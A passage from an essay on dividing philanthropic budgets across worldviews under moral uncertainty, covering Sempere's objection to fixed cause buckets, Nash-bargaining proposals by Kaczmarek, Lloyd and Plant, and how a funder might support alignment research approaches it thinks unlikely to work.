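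When a reader asked how many worldviews one person can reasonably keep in mind, Chappell suggested separating them only when there is a conflict of principle between different kinds of values, and letting ordinary causes compete within each worldview. This keeps the list short, but people will disagree about which conflicts are deep enough to justify a separate worldview.

Another response is to fund research to reduce the uncertainty. A commenter on *The train to crazy town* wanted much more research on questions such as which animals are sentient, since the answers could change the whole allocation. Open Philanthropy once planned a "worldview investigations" team to document the debatable beliefs behind its choice of causes and invite criticism of them. Research can narrow the factual disagreements but may not change the ones about values.

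### When separate budgets waste money

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects to giving each cause a fixed amount every year. In an invented example of the problem, an extra $1 million in the first year would save 100 lives if spent on health, or pay for one good AI safety project. In the second year, health has fewer promising opportunities and AI safety has more, so the same sum would save 50 lives or pay for two projects.

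Suppose the funder moves $1 million from AI safety to health in the first year and moves it back in the second. The health budget saves 100 more lives in the first year and 50 fewer in the second, while the AI safety budget pays for one fewer project and then two more. Over the two years, the funder has saved 50 more lives and paid for one more project with the same money. The objection is strong because it doesn't require anyone to say how many lives a project is worth. Even people who think the two can't be compared should prefer more of both.

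Sempere considers two remedies. The funder could let the buckets trade, but the terms might depend on how stubborn or skilful each side's negotiator was. Sempere prefers estimating the relative value of work in different causes and applying the same estimates every year. He guesses that better estimates would cost less than $10 million, which is little for a foundation with tens of billions. But he describes such estimates as very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future, which presumably includes much of alignment.

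The objection applies to a simple version of the practice, and Sempere admits to knowing little about how Open Philanthropy worked internally. Karnofsky's 2018 plan already allowed for deals, such as giving the long-term bucket more money if the risk of civilisation collapsing rose above an agreed level and less if it fell below another. Karnofsky also defended fairly stable budgets because they let specialists plan ahead without comparing every grant with every other cause. The funder may reasonably accept some waste in return, but it can't know how much it is wasting without making some of the comparisons it hoped to avoid.

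In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) try to give the practice a better philosophical foundation. They call Open Philanthropy's stated rationale "somewhat imprecise", but share the intuition that someone torn between two moral theories should divide donations in proportion to their credence in each. They also show that dividing them mechanically can waste all of the donations.

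In one example, a donor gives equal credence to a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. If the donor splits the money evenly between the theories, half goes to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, and their effects cancel out. Yet both theories imply that mosquito nets would do some good.

Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore imagine a market in which each theory has a representative, who owns a share of the money equal to the donor's credence in that theory and can spend it alone or make a deal. To choose among deals, they use a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies together each side's gain compared with having no deal and selects the deal with the highest product. Suppose there are two representatives with equal shares. Spending everything on one's favourite programme is worth 10 to that representative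 and −10 to the other, while spending everything on nets is worth 3 to both. With no deal, each funds their own favourite and gets 5 − 5 = 0. With nets, each gets 3, and the product of 9 is the highest available. So all the money goes to nets, which neither representative would have chosen alone.

In the example of X and Y, this method leaves the 5% and 95% shares unchanged, because the representative of the first worldview has nothing to offer the other, who would rather spend on Y. Changing the 1,000 to a billion would make no difference, since multiplying all of one side's values by the same number doesn't affect the bargain. Kaczmarek and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a worldview with a tiny credence can't take over the budget through enormous claimed stakes. Someone who thinks the stakes really are enormous will see it as the method's main fault.

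A further difficulty is that bargains depend on which decisions people consider together. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt call this the *problem of small worlds*. Two representatives may find no deal on either of two choices taken separately, but if they bargain over both at once, each can give way on the choice that matters less to them. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that a person should bargain over all the plans they can currently decide on. That would also deal with Sempere's objection in many cases. A foundation can plan its spending several years ahead, so the bargain between its buckets should cover several years' money, which would make the trade between health and AI safety possible.

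Some decisions can't be divided, such as whether to release a powerful AI system. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest either holding a lottery weighted by credence or taking the option most likely to win it. One of them finds the lottery plausible, but another finds it "wildly unattractive".

### Backing alignment research without believing in it

In 2016 Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy would give substantial resources to work on AI risk, even though he thought it more likely than not that the work would have no impact.

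That decision concerned how much money AI risk should get compared with other causes. Choosing among rival approaches to alignment differs because the researchers mostly want the same result and disagree about what will achieve it. A funder can compare their approaches by a single measure, such as how much each reduces the chance of catastrophe, so the argument from incomparable values has little force here. The arguments from diminishing returns and from keeping options open still apply, as they do in Kitcher's models of dividing researchers among theories.

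Karnofsky's description of how the foundation judged grants in 2016 suggests how a grant-maker could support an approach without believing in it. When staff couldn't compare a grant with giving cash to poor people, they often asked whether it was reasonably likely to strengthen an important part of the community working on the cause. They also set a lower bar in causes that seemed especially promising or neglected. A grant could meet these standards by training good researchers or showing why an approach fails.

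His 2014 post offers a similar argument for backing new ideas in general. He thinks most are flawed but often contain an important insight, so promoting one can be worthwhile if it leads people to test and improve it. His example is GiveWell, whose first recommendations he thinks were based on overoptimistic figures. He thinks following them did good largely by drawing attention to an organisation that was quickly improving. This argument supports funding an unlikely alignment approach mainly when other researchers will examine the results.

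Approaches to AI risk can also work against each other, like the fertility and contraception programmes. Suppose a funder gives half its money to a campaign to shut down the leading AI laboratories and half to safety teams whose work helps those laboratories win public trust. Each grant might undo some of the other's effect, and both sides might prefer to spend the money on independent testing. A funder who judged each grant only by its own worldview's standards would miss this.

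How a donor should divide its money also depends on what other donors fund. Chappell suggests that the best way to move society's overall spending towards the ideal division may be to give everything to the most neglected of the causes society should fund. A commenter thought this could apply even to Coefficient Giving, since the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025 was only about 0.001% of the world's economic output. But in a small field like alignment, a large funder can provide much of the money, which gives it more reason to divide its own grants.

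A funder that backs several worldviews should say how likely it thinks each funded approach is to work. Otherwise, when it funds an approach it gives a 5% chance, a newcomer might take the grant as a sign that experts expect the approach to work. The student in Benson-Tilsen's warning might misread Joan's grant to study chip shortages in the same way.
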